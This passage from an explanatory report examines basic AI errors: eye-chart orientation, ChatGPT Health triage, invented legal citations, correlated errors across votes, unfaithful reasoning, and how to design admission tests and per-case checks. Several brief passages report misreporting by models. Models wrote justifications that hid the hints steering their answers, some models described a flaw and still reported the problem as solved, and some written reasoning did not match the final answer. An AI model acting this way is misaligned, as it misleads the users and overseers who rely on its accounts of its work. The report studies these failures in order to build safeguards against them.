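| Gemini | 43.0% | 64.4% | 0.0% | 6.8% |

Blind guessing would score about 25%. All four products did well on the chart pointing right, which is how an E normally looks.

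Each product tended to repeat one mistake. A single wrong direction accounted for 53% to 80% of the errors, depending on the product and mode. Grok and Gemini mostly answered "right", much as GPT-4o relied on standard anatomy when answering questions about flipped scans. Claude read upward-pointing letters as pointing down, although in fast mode it scored 100% on the chart where the letters did point down.

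Longer reasoning raised Grok's score by 32.5 points and Gemini's by 21.4, but hardly helped Claude. The written rule raised Grok's fast-mode score by 24.9 points, made little difference to GPT, and lowered the scores of Claude and Gemini by about 8 to 13 points. The rule should have helped Claude and Gemini if they had simply not known how to name the direction of an E.

On the charts with a single direction, the products gave every letter the same label in 96% to 100% of fast trials. Gemini did so in 96%, so a user checking its answer for contradictions would usually have found none, even though its overall accuracy was 43.0%. Comparing products would have revealed more contradictions, since all four named the same direction for only 31.8% of the letters in fast mode.

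A product can easily achieve this kind of consistency by judging one letter and repeating the label 61 times. Results were less consistent across separate trials. When different people ran the same test, Grok's fast mode settled on the same direction 50% of the time and Claude's thinking mode 60%.

The repetition also means that the 50,420 judgments contain much less information than the same number of independent judgments would. The study's margins of error are too narrow because they treat the letters on a chart as independent. For example, GPT's lower score in thinking mode comes mostly from about 440 letters that it wrongly read as pointing up, enough to fill only seven charts. That decline could be due to chance, but the gap between GPT and Gemini is far too large to be explained that way.

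With the written rule, Claude scored 98.6% in an earlier evaluation through the API, but 71.7% in the app's fast mode and 73.8% in its thinking mode. Nearly all of this 25-to-27-point gap came from the chart pointing up, which Claude read perfectly through the API.

The study emphasises that gap, but the gap reversed when the prompt left out the rule. Claude's API score fell to 50.1%, while its app scores rose to about 80% and 83%. A result from the API was therefore a poor guide to the app, and vice versa.

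This study cannot establish what caused the difference. The app may have resized the images or added instructions, and the researchers did not always record which model version they used. Anyone who repeats the test next year may be testing a different product under the same name.

A product that can't tell which way the letters point can't check a patient's answers against a photograph of the chart. But the study didn't test that harder task, so it found a basic failure without showing a prerequisite violation.

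### Textbook emergencies and less obvious ones

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises consumers on how soon to see a clinician. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the product with 60 descriptions of patients. Each had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether family or friends played down the symptoms. The product had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to an emergency department immediately.

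In an additional test with four textbook emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses. The main test included two less obvious emergencies, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). For these, 33 of 64 responses recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

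Its explanations often included the knowledge it needed. For the asthma patient, it described slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of inadequate breathing, then argued that this didn't prove immediate danger. It also correctly identified ketoacidosis, which is by definition an emergency, but sometimes recommended care outside hospital. It seems to have stated the relevant knowledge without applying it. But the explanations are imperfect evidence, because a model's account of its reasoning can differ from what it computed, as Claude's account of carrying the 1 did.

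The 52% failure rate comes from only two illnesses, each described with and without test results. ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency in 28 of 32 responses about asthma but 5 of 32 about ketoacidosis. A different pair of illnesses could have produced a very different rate, so the figure isn't an estimate of what share of real emergencies the product would miss.

The same study found a simpler fault in a safety feature. ChatGPT Health can show a banner with a crisis line number. For a 27-year-old man with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the description contained only his symptoms and history. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added normal laboratory results, which are irrelevant to his suicide risk, it appeared in none. A benchmark that tested only the underlying model could miss this failure.

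Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the 60 basic descriptions to six other models. On the four that described clear emergencies, the models chose too low a level in 17% of responses to the original prompt. The rate was 50% when they received the same facts in a patient's style and answered in their own words, and 21% when they received that patient-style message but had to reply with one letter.

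In every failure behind the 50%, the model had told the patient to get care the same day. The scale has no same-day level, so the two language models that marked the answers counted this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". Many answers also told the patient to go to hospital if a particular sign appeared, but the test used a single message, so this advice couldn't be followed up.

Free-text answers don't always look worse than multiple-choice ones. In a separate experiment with a newly written asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 responses when it had to choose a letter, but in all 25 when it used its own words. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not access ChatGPT Health in their region, so they can't say how its results would have changed with a different answer format. But their experiment shows that a single prompt format is a poor basis for estimating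 a failure rate.

Newer models made fewer such errors in at least one test, though the cases differed. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, published in November 2026, asked three chatbots about breathing problems. In high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. The chatbots that missed more warning signs also underestimated more emergencies. Some of these errors may have begun when the chatbot failed to recognise a symptom, unlike ChatGPT Health's error with the asthma patient.

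A chatbot's stated confidence may not help a user spot its mistakes. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots reported high confidence in their answers for all 23 emergencies they missed, and in 95.6% of all their rated answers. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, all 23 ratings would be high about 36% of the time (0.956²³ ≈ 0.36).

### Legal arguments that cite invented cases

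Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions. Anyone with a legal database can check whether a decision exists, but AI products can write a fluent argument based on one that doesn't. They can also attribute invented quotations to a real decision, which is harder to catch because the citation leads to a real case.

Chief Judge Jennifer Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, lists 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements in one appeal brief. One misstatement was that an earlier decision had reversed a penalty, when it had upheld it. The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit concluded that the lawyer had used AI to draft much or all of the brief without checking it. It fined her $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more candid.

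A legal point can be correct even when the case cited for it does not exist. In two Romanian extradition appeals in 2026, England's Crown Prosecution Service cited two invented decisions to show that courts still followed an earlier House of Lords ruling, the Law Gazette reports. Solicitors Journal's *Tobosaru v Romania* reports that AI had generated the false citations and that the judge agreed the ruling was still good law.

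This comes close to a prerequisite violation, because a correct statement of law came with a false answer to the more basic question of which cases support it. But the statement didn't depend on the invented cases, since the real ruling justified it. A reader who relied on the false citations would still have had no valid reason to believe the statement.

Several people also missed the errors at first. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* reports that a junior barrister repeated the citations in a second document, and that nobody noticed the errors when the court considered whether to allow the appeals. The barrister later questioned the citations, shortly before the other side did.

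A second CPS case shows how hard it can be to trace an error. Rose (2026) reports in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* that a prosecutor referred three times to a non-existent decision when explaining why a child's prosecution should continue. The child's barrister accepted that several of the principles drawn from it were uncontroversial, and the court rejected her criticisms of the others. The judges didn't say how the citation had arisen. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) reports that the Guardian understood the citation came from an AI answer to an internet search.

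Both the model and the lawyer contribute to such errors. A false citation of this kind reaches a court only if an AI product invents it and the person who files it doesn't catch it:

false citations filed = citations drafted with AI × share invented × share of inventions missed

Suppose lawyers draft 20,000 citations with an AI product, the product makes up 1% of them, and the lawyers miss 5% of the made-up ones. Ten false citations will reach the courts. Halving either percentage would halve that number, so the blame for the ten can't be meaningfully divided between the model and the lawyers. If a better product made up only 0.5% but lawyers trusted it more and missed 10%, ten would still reach the courts.

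Courts hold the lawyer responsible for checking, whatever produced the error. Lawyers still need to check the output of products that search real legal documents. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such products. Those figures describe older versions and measure the products' output before any lawyer could correct it.

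### Counting incidents

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps the main count of these cases. His database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus some in which AI use was only alleged. It contained 2,334 cases worldwide in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

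Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 US entries in October. People representing themselves accounted for 885 (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). The database does not identify the AI product in 466 of the entries involving lawyers. ChatGPT is the most common of the products it does identify, but some of the others are sold specifically to lawyers.

The pattern is similar in Britain. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally attributes 64% of 100 confirmed or suspected cases to people without a lawyer and 18% to lawyers. These shares don't show which group makes more mistakes per filing, because nobody knows how many filings each group prepared with AI.

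The number of cases seems to be falling. Charlotin's database has 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from the fourth by late November. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models. AI use in law has probably grown over the same period. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer trainees used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If the fall in cases is real, the error rate per filing has probably fallen even faster.

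But some of the fall may disappear as older decisions are added to the database. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. At the end of December 2025 the database contained only about 712 cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Charlotin must therefore have added about 230 of those earlier cases during 2026, far more than the difference of 86 between this year's first and third quarters. Late additions will probably raise the most recent quarters most. Lawyers may also be checking more carefully, or invented quotations may be going unnoticed where invented cases would be caught.

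Some incidents in such lists may not involve AI. On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a brief. The lawyer who wrote it denied using generative AI for the section containing them. The court didn't determine where the citations came from, and the lawyer's denial doesn't prove that AI wasn't used. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) points out that a different tracker, run by Axis Intelligence, nevertheless listed the case as an AI incident.

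News reports favour mistakes that are embarrassing and easy to recognise. *A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, June 2026) described AI hallucinations in a large accounting firm's report about AI. An ordinary wrong figure in a report on another subject would be less likely to make the news, even if it did more damage. Collections of reported incidents can therefore prove that a failure happens in real use, but they can't show how often users encounter it.

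Researchers can estimate an error rate by checking a whole body of work instead of waiting for complaints. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 were hallucinated. That is about one in 755 of all references audited, but the rate for 2025 must be higher because the total includes earlier years. The audit found that preprint sites and journals caught only a fraction of the errors.

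## What a basic error does to a chain of reasoning

A wrong figure near the start of a calculation can make every later result wrong, whereas an invented reference can sit in a paper without changing its results. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the model completes the task correctly 82% of the time (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). If the model or its user catches and fixes four out of five errors, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the success rate rises to 96% (0.998²⁰ ≈ 0.96).

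Errors are rarely independent. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives limits on the success rate that hold whether or not they are. For this task, with 20 steps that each carry a 1% risk of error, the limits are 80% and 99%. The success rate is 80% if no two errors fall in the same task, because the 20 risks then add up to 20%. It is 99% if all the errors fall in the same 1% of tasks, since further errors don't matter once a task has failed. A misread weight, for example, makes a calculated dose wrong whether it ruins one step or ten.

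For a given error rate per step, a chain of reasoning is more dependable when its errors cluster. But clustered errors are harder to repair, because comparing steps with one another, asking the question again and taking a vote among the answers all work best when the errors differ.

The simple model also assumes that every step matters equally. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that the errors that matter occur at a few key points, so a long chain may be less fragile than the 20-step calculation suggests. A basic fact that many later steps depend on is likely to be one of those points.

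### Errors that every attempt shares

A *common-cause error* is a single false belief or misreading that makes several steps, attempts or models wrong at once. The chat products in the eye-chart study made this kind of error when they repeated one wrong direction down a whole chart.

The two hypothetical models below each complete 82% of tasks correctly on a single attempt. The first model's attempts are independent. The second misreads a basic fact in one task out of ten, in the same way on every attempt. Its attempts at the other tasks are independent and correct 91% of the time. For both models, all wrong answers to a given task are the same.

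| | One attempt right | Majority of 5 right | Majority of 25 right | Wrong when all 5 agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 82% | 96% | Over 99.9% | 0.05% |
| Shared misreading | 82% | 89% | 90% | 15% |

Voting can't raise the second model's accuracy above 90%, because more attempts don't correct the tasks it misreads. Agreement is also poor evidence that its answer is right, since 15% of its answers are wrong when all five attempts agree, compared with 18% for a single attempt. More generally, Aksu proves that as the number of votes grows, the share of majorities that are wrong approaches the share of cases in which a shared cause makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right.

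*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, as agents that search for and read documents before answering. Each model made ten attempts at each of 200 questions that required combining facts from different passages. Mehta called a model consistent on a question if its ten attempts followed at most two different sequences of actions. Models were consistent in 61 cases on hard questions, and the marking scheme counted the model's usual answer as wrong in 52 of them.

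That ratio looks worse than it is. Mehta called a question hard if the four models together got it right less than 40% of the time, so most answers to these questions had to be wrong. About 30% of the 52 were in fact right but worded differently from the key, such as "Kelly Osbourne" for "Kelly Lee Osbourne". With more lenient marking, consistent answers to hard questions were 9 to 16 percentage points more accurate than inconsistent ones. Marking can distort such counts even more in other fields. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) examined 152 apparent errors on three benchmarks drawn from public sources and traced 148 to the benchmark or its marking.

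In Mehta's results for all 200 questions, majority voting over three runs raised accuracy by at most 2 points. When all three runs agreed, the answer was still wrong about one time in eight for three of the models and about one time in four for Gemini 3 Pro. Consistent mistakes made up 61% of Claude's errors but only 25% of errors by Llama 3.1 70B, the model that gained the most from voting.

Asking several different models helps more, but less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models averaged about 75%, and their majority vote scored 84.3%. If each model had scored 75% and their errors had been independent, the majority vote would have scored about 98%.

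The vote beat the average model by almost 10 points. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help, because the best single model scored 90.5%, but this is a good reason not to vote only if you already know which model is best. They also report that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, much as the products in ClinEdge did. That figure may be inflated by questions that only one or two models missed, since agreement is automatic with one model and likely with two.

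Aksu gives a formula for how many independent voters a group is worth. If the group has *n* members and their errors have a correlation of *γ*, the effective number is:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*γ*)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that when different models estimated quantities, they tended to err on the same questions in the same direction, and their errors had a correlation of 0.591. Thirty estimates from different models were therefore worth about 1.65 independent ones, and adding more models could not raise that above 1.7. Similar training text is one possible reason, and mistakes in the answer key explain only a small part of the pattern.

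It is unclear how much choosing models from different developers would help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer make more similar errors, and *Hidden Clones* (2026) describes questions about images on which related models helped outvote the best model's right answer. But neither the estimation study nor Manrique and colleagues found a clear effect of this kind. The 2025 study also found that more accurate models make more similar errors. If that still holds, a second opinion from another leading model may help less than one would expect from its accuracy.

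### Where an error starts and where it shows

If repeating the question doesn't expose an error, someone may still find it in the written reasoning, but the first step that looks wrong isn't always where the error began. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of reasoning about what had damaged the insulin-producing cells in the pancreas of a ten-year-old boy with newly diagnosed diabetes.

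Step 2 stated a cause without support. Steps 3 and 4 then correctly described genetic risk and the immune cells involved in type 1 diabetes. The only obvious mistake was in step 5, which referred to "furosemide-producing beta cells", although furosemide is a drug that makes patients pass more urine. An ordinary step-by-step checker marked step 5 as the error, but correcting the drug's name would have left the unsupported claim in step 2.

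Their own method also checks whether each step provides a sound basis for the next, then rewrites suspect steps to see whether the inconsistency disappears. They tested it on 450 medical reasoning chains, half of which contained a deliberate error. Depending on the checking model, it found the first wrong step in 27% to 42% of the faulty chains and wrongly flagged 13% to 51% of the sound ones. On school mathematics, it found the first wrong step in 68% to 81% of faulty solutions. The checking models were not the strongest available in 2026, but the gap between the two subjects suggests that medical reasoning is harder to check because a false premise can lead to many statements that are individually true.

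Nananukul and Kejriwal saw the same pattern in answers to medical exam questions. Two Qwen models gave equally fluent explanations that differed on one anatomical fact, and that fact decided the answer. According to the researchers, the models they tested typically reached wrong answers by reasoning confidently from a wrong premise.

A basic error can also undermine advanced mathematics. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, give an example from an olympiad problem about sequences. The solution depended on the roots of this equation:

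*r*ᵏ + *r*ᵏ⁻¹ + … + *r* − *k* = 0

The model claimed that every root other than 1 has an absolute value below 1. When *k* = 2, the equation factors as (*r* − 1)(*r* + 2) = 0, so −2 is a root and the claim is false. In fact, no root can have an absolute value below 1, because the *k* powers of *r* then couldn't add up to *k*.

The model used the claim to argue that the differences between successive terms eventually become constant. The sequences that solve the problem do have constant differences, so someone who checked only the final answer could have missed the error.

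### Right answers with flawed working

Models often reach the right answer despite mistakes in their reasoning. *GRACE* (2026) tested models on reasoning from a supplied text. Of the chains with at least one step that was unfaithful to the text, 49.5% still reached the right answer. In some cases the model had relied on remembered facts that happened to be right, and in others it corrected its conclusion in a later step.

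In medicine, a model's predictions can be much more accurate than its reasoning. In *Right Prediction, Wrong Reasoning* (2025), the best model predicted rheumatoid arthritis correctly about 95% of the time, but medical experts judged nearly 68% of its reasoning incorrect. If both figures cover the same cases, at least 63% of them had a correct prediction but incorrect reasoning.

Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, found a lower rate on Spain's exam for specialist medical training. They asked four open models to explain why they accepted or rejected each option. Between 13% and 38% of the models' right answers rejected at least one wrong option for an unsound reason. The models were about as confident in these answers as in the others. The models were fairly small, and the language model that marked the reasons also counted vague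 ones as unsound.

In science and mathematics, models sometimes guess or search for an answer when the question calls for a derivation. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) classified 8.2% to 44.1% of leading models' right answers as such invalid shortcuts. The rate rose from 2.2% on common problems to 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions.

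Some of these shortcuts are still reliable. One problem asked for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model estimated that the primes were near 200,162, tested the odd numbers around there and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it avoids the intended number theory, so the solution is only weak evidence that the model can do that number theory. But the matching product proves that the answer is right, because a whole number has only one factorisation into primes.

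Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because their automatic judge found only 61% of the shortcuts that human experts identified. But in the same sample, the judge also wrongly flagged about 17% of the solutions experts considered sound. False alarms could therefore outnumber missed shortcuts in problem sets where shortcuts are uncommon.

A user who needs only a correct answer may lose nothing if the reasoning behind it is flawed. The flaw matters when someone reuses the reasoning. For example, a doctor who accepts a correct diagnosis for a wrong reason may apply that reason to the next patient and reach a wrong diagnosis.

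### What written reasoning reveals

A model's written reasoning can serve as an argument for its answer or as a record of how it reached that answer. The reasoning can be valuable as an argument even if it is a poor record. A reader who can verify every step of a derivation has good reason to accept the result, whatever the model computed internally. If the argument depends on a false step, it fails, although its conclusion may still be true.

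Written reasoning is much less dependable as a record of how a model reached its answer. Claude described adding numbers by carrying the 1, when its internal computation had combined a rough sum with a final digit. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews experiments in which hints pushed models towards a particular answer. The models usually chose that answer and wrote a justification for it, but almost never acknowledged the hint. Reasoning that looks complete can therefore omit an important influence on the answer.

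The same review describes *silent correction*, in which the written reasoning contains an error that doesn't affect the final answer. A model might write that the longest side of a triangle is 16 but use the correct value, 13, to calculate the perimeter, so anyone following the written steps would get a different answer.

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into models' reasoning on grade-school word problems. In one case, the reasoning concluded that the answer was $20, but the model's final answer was the correct $18. Three DeepSeek-R1 models gave the right final answer without correcting the reasoning in 55% to 78% of cases. They openly corrected the error in fewer than 6%.

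Models recovered from their own errors far less often. When no errors were inserted, they reached the right final answer through wrong reasoning on at most 1.9% of problems. Phan and colleagues call this the recovery rate, but they calculate it over all problems, including those on which the reasoning was right. Of the problems on which the reasoning went wrong, the four models tested recovered on between 0% and 11%, depending on the model and the test.

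A likely explanation is that an inserted error conflicts with what the model would otherwise compute, while a natural error is often produced by that computation. The model can reject 3 + 4 = 6 because it can add 3 and 4. But if it misunderstands a unit, it will probably use the same misunderstanding to check its work. The assumption that a model catches four in five errors may therefore be reasonable for slips but far too optimistic for errors caused by a false belief.

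Silent correction may also be rare in ordinary use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for it in models' normal reasoning and found only cases that the models had probably seen in training.

A model's internal activity sometimes contains signs of an error that don't appear in its written reasoning. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), Yuan, Su and colleagues trained a simple classifier on models' internal activity to tell right reasoning from wrong. It scored 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models' stated confidence hardly differed, averaging 4.87 out of 5 for right reasoning and 4.55 for wrong. The classifier already scored 0.79 after the first step, so it may partly have been recognising difficult questions. Four attempts to use the signal to fix errors failed.

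### Checking a result without trusting the model

Aksu's main result shows how much a check is worth. Let *β* be the chance that the check accepts a right answer, and *α* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If an answer passes:

odds of being right after the check = odds before × *β* / *α*

A proof checker such as Lean has an *α* close to zero. Suppose a model that believes 91 is prime (it is 7 × 13) tries to prove that for every whole number *n* there is a prime larger than *n*. Lean will reject the proof if it relies on that belief, so if Lean accepts the proof, the theorem stands whatever the model gets wrong about primes.

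The remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't match what the mathematician meant. If someone leaves out "larger than *n*", the theorem means only that a prime exists. The model can then give 2 as the example every time, and Lean will correctly accept the proof even though the result is useless. A mathematician therefore has to read the statement and its definitions and confirm that the proof adds no unproved assumptions, but doesn't have to read the proof itself.

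Mathematicians can rely on the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis because Lean checked every line in November 2026. If nothing had checked the proof and each line had an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance that every line was right would be about one in 24 million.

A diagnosis usually has no such check. Suppose a model reads chest films and gets the diagnosis right, including which lung is affected, 80% of the time, or at odds of 4 to 1. A second reader accepts 90% of the right diagnoses and 30% of the wrong ones. Among the accepted diagnoses, the odds triple to 12 to 1, so 92% are right.

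Now suppose the wrong diagnoses come from films that software has flipped. A second reader who looks at the same films without checking their orientation will accept the wrong diagnoses as readily as the right ones. The check then leaves the odds unchanged, and still only 80% of accepted diagnoses are right. A doctor who listens to the patient's chest can do better because the sounds don't depend on the film.

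A simple check can sometimes show that there isn't enough evidence for a diagnosis. In *Grading the Graders* (2026), a model made a definite diagnosis with a stated confidence of 0.7, although the case included no laboratory results. A human reviewer had marked the answer correct, but a fixed rule that calculated a risk score from the recorded facts gave a range of 3 to 8, too wide to support the diagnosis. Such checks could be useful because models seem to struggle when information is missing. *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, from Mass General Brigham, describes a study of 21 models that were getting better at diagnosis from full information but still did poorly at listing the possible diagnoses when information was lacking.

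Legal opinions fall between these cases. A lawyer can check that a statute exists and read what it says without relying on the model, which would catch many errors. When the models in Manrique and colleagues' study answered in their own words without internet access, only about half of the legal provisions they cited were correct. It takes judgment to decide whether a real statute applies to a client's situation, and the lawyer may not learn whether it does until a court rules.

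### How much a known failure should lower trust

The school mathematics results from Cui and colleagues allow a rough estimate of what a basic failure means on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 16.0% of all questions, and 15.1% of the prerequisites of those it got right. By Bayes' rule, its chance of answering a question correctly after failing one of the prerequisites is about:

0.840 × 0.151 / 0.160 ≈ 0.79

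The failure lowers the estimate by only 5 percentage points, from 84% to 79%. For the pupils, the same calculation gives a fall from 80% to 25%, although the doubts about how the study handled their answers apply here too. A teacher who learns that a pupil can't add has good reason to distrust the pupil's multiplication, but a similar failure by Claude would on average be only weak evidence that its harder answer is wrong.

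That average can be badly wrong for a particular answer, because it combines cases in which the model used the prerequisite with cases in which it didn't. For a single answer, the extra risk from a known failure is roughly:

extra risk = *d* × *f* × (1 − *r*) × (1 − *c*)

Here *d* is the chance that the answer depends on the basic item, and *f* is how often the model gets the item wrong when the answer depends on it. The model repairs a share *r* of those errors, and an independent check catches a share *c* of the rest.

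Suppose a model reads "per day" as "per dose" three times in ten. When it calculates a child's amoxicillin dose and nothing corrects the mistake, the added risk of a wrong dose is 30%. If a pharmacist recalculates the dose from the child's weight and catches 95% of the errors, the added risk falls to 1.5%. The misreading adds no risk to the model's explanation of how amoxicillin kills bacteria, because that explanation doesn't use the unit.

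Each of these numbers requires different evidence. Researchers can estimate *f* by repeatedly testing the product people use. They can estimate *d* by changing the basic fact and seeing whether the answer changes. The written reasoning offers clues, but a model may use a fact without mentioning it or mention one it didn't use. Phan and colleagues' results suggest that *r* is small for a model's own errors, at least in mathematics. *c* depends on whether the checker has evidence unaffected by the original error.

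If Lean has accepted a proof, *c* is close to 1, so a known failure elsewhere should hardly change anyone's confidence in the theorem. If a diagnosis depends on telling left from right, a model known to confuse them deserves little trust about the side until someone confirms it from the patient or a correctly labelled scan. In many medical and legal uses, *d* and *r* are unknown, so a user who knows of a relevant failure can't put a number on the risk, but can check the basic fact directly before relying on the answer.

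## Tests of basic knowledge before high-stakes delegation

An organisation that relies on a model can check basic facts systematically instead of leaving this to each user. It can set an *admission test*, which a product must pass once before it is used for a type of work, or a *per-case check*, which confirms the basic facts of each case before the model proceeds. For a product that recommends antibiotic doses for children, an admission test might consist of several hundred questions about units and body weight. A per-case check would confirm each child's weight and whether it is in pounds or kilograms. If the product fails the test or a case fails the check, a person does the work instead.

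### Designing an admission test

The test should cover what the work logically requires. For the antibiotic product, that includes converting pounds to kilograms, telling a daily dose from a single dose, and noticing when the patient's weight is missing. It doesn't include balancing chemical equations, even though pharmacists learn that first. The test also needs ordinary cases with nothing wrong in them, or a product could pass by flagging a problem in every case.

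Tests that concentrate on what a model does worst can miss the step that most affects its final answer. In *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026) divided 10 tasks involving images or video into 46 smaller ones. They gave 12 models the correct answer to a smaller task, an incorrect answer, or no answer, and recorded how the final answer changed. In one task, accuracy was lowest on the fifth step, but supplying the correct answer to the second step raised accuracy on the final question from 27% to 65%.

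On average, supplying the most helpful prerequisite gave 84% of the improvement that came from supplying all of them. In tasks with many prerequisites, the most helpful one gave 76% of the improvement, while the one that models were worst at gave 36%.

These figures slightly overstate the gain from the most helpful prerequisite, because Hu and colleagues chose that prerequisite by how much it improved results. They also drew some correct answers on the picture, which may have helped models in ways that having the skill would not. Testers can still copy the method by supplying or altering each basic fact, seeing which ones change the final answer, and asking most of their questions about those facts.

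The number of trials depends on how rare a failure the testers want to rule out. If a product fails a type of question with probability *p*, it will get through *n* independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

A product with no failures in 300 trials therefore has an upper bound of about 1% on its failure rate. If the true rate were just under 1%, a product that calculated 10,000 doses a year would still make nearly 100 of these mistakes annually.

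The rule also requires independent trials. Suppose testers ask 30 questions ten times each, and the product gets each question either always right or always wrong. The 300 attempts then provide only as much information as 30, so the upper bound is about 10%. Testers learn more by changing the patient, the numbers and the wording than by repeating a prompt.

Requiring no failures at all is hard on good products:

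| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 300 trials |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% |

This threshold will usually reject a product with a failure rate of 0.5%, even if the hospital would accept that rate. Allowing one failure in 475 trials gives the same upper bound of 1% and raises that product's chance of passing from 22% to 31%. Larger tests with the same bound would raise it further.

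Each essential skill needs its own threshold, because an average can hide a serious weakness. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, estimated the abilities of six AI systems and asked 410 employees which abilities their work requires. They combine ability levels *θₖ*, weighted by importance *wₖ*, into a suitability score:

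*S* = (Σ *wₖθₖᵖ*)^(1/*p*)

Here *p* sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. If two equally important abilities have levels of 16 and 1, their ordinary average (*p* = 1) is 8.5. As *p* approaches 0, the score approaches the geometric mean, which Prunty and colleagues use and which is 4 in this example. As *p* falls towards minus infinity, the score approaches the level of the weakest ability, 1. When the work can't be done without a particular skill, such as reading the unit of a dose, the weakest ability is the one to look at. Prunty and colleagues recommend using their scores to decide which uses to pilot, but not to replace the pilot.

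Finally, testers should run the test through the product that staff will use, with the same instructions, tools and settings, and run it again after every update. In the eye-chart study, the same written rule improved Claude's results through the API and worsened them in the app. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) models a coding agent's ability as the sum of one part for the language model and another for the *scaffold*, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. If that held generally, testers could measure the two parts separately and add them, but a simple sum can't explain the eye-chart result.

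### Designing a per-case check

A check on each case should cover facts that the case depends on and that someone can confirm without the model. These might be the patient's identity and weight, the side of the body, or whether a scan is attached. The confirmation should come from a separate source, such as the patient's record or a side marker on the film. A model that misreads a film will probably misread it again, and some products gave the same wrong answer every time on the eye charts.

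It's better to compare two sources than to ask the model twice. For example, a simple program could compare the weight a parent enters with the last weight in the child's record, and stop if they differ by more than a third. Confusing pounds with kilograms changes the figure by a factor of 2.2, so the program would catch that mistake without stopping for a few months' normal growth. Catching smaller errors would require a tighter threshold, which would cause more false alarms.

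A failed check also has to stop the product from continuing. Some models in Yang and Wang's engineering tests described a flaw in a problem and then reported the problem as solved, so a warning in the text isn't enough. A hospital can test this by deleting the patient's weight from a practice case, or attaching the wrong scan, and seeing whether the product stops.

Checking would take less work if the model could identify its likely errors. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested this on a graduate economics exam by having models rate the difficulty of each task from 1 to 10. The ratings picked out the very hardest tasks but barely tracked the models' success on the rest. Adding a red herring hurt performance most on problems the models had rated as easy.

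A model's internal activity may be more informative. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of open models, recorded after the models read a question but before they began to answer. The classifiers predicted correct answers better than the models' stated confidence did. Their predictive ability carried over to unfamiliar factual questions but much less to mathematical reasoning.

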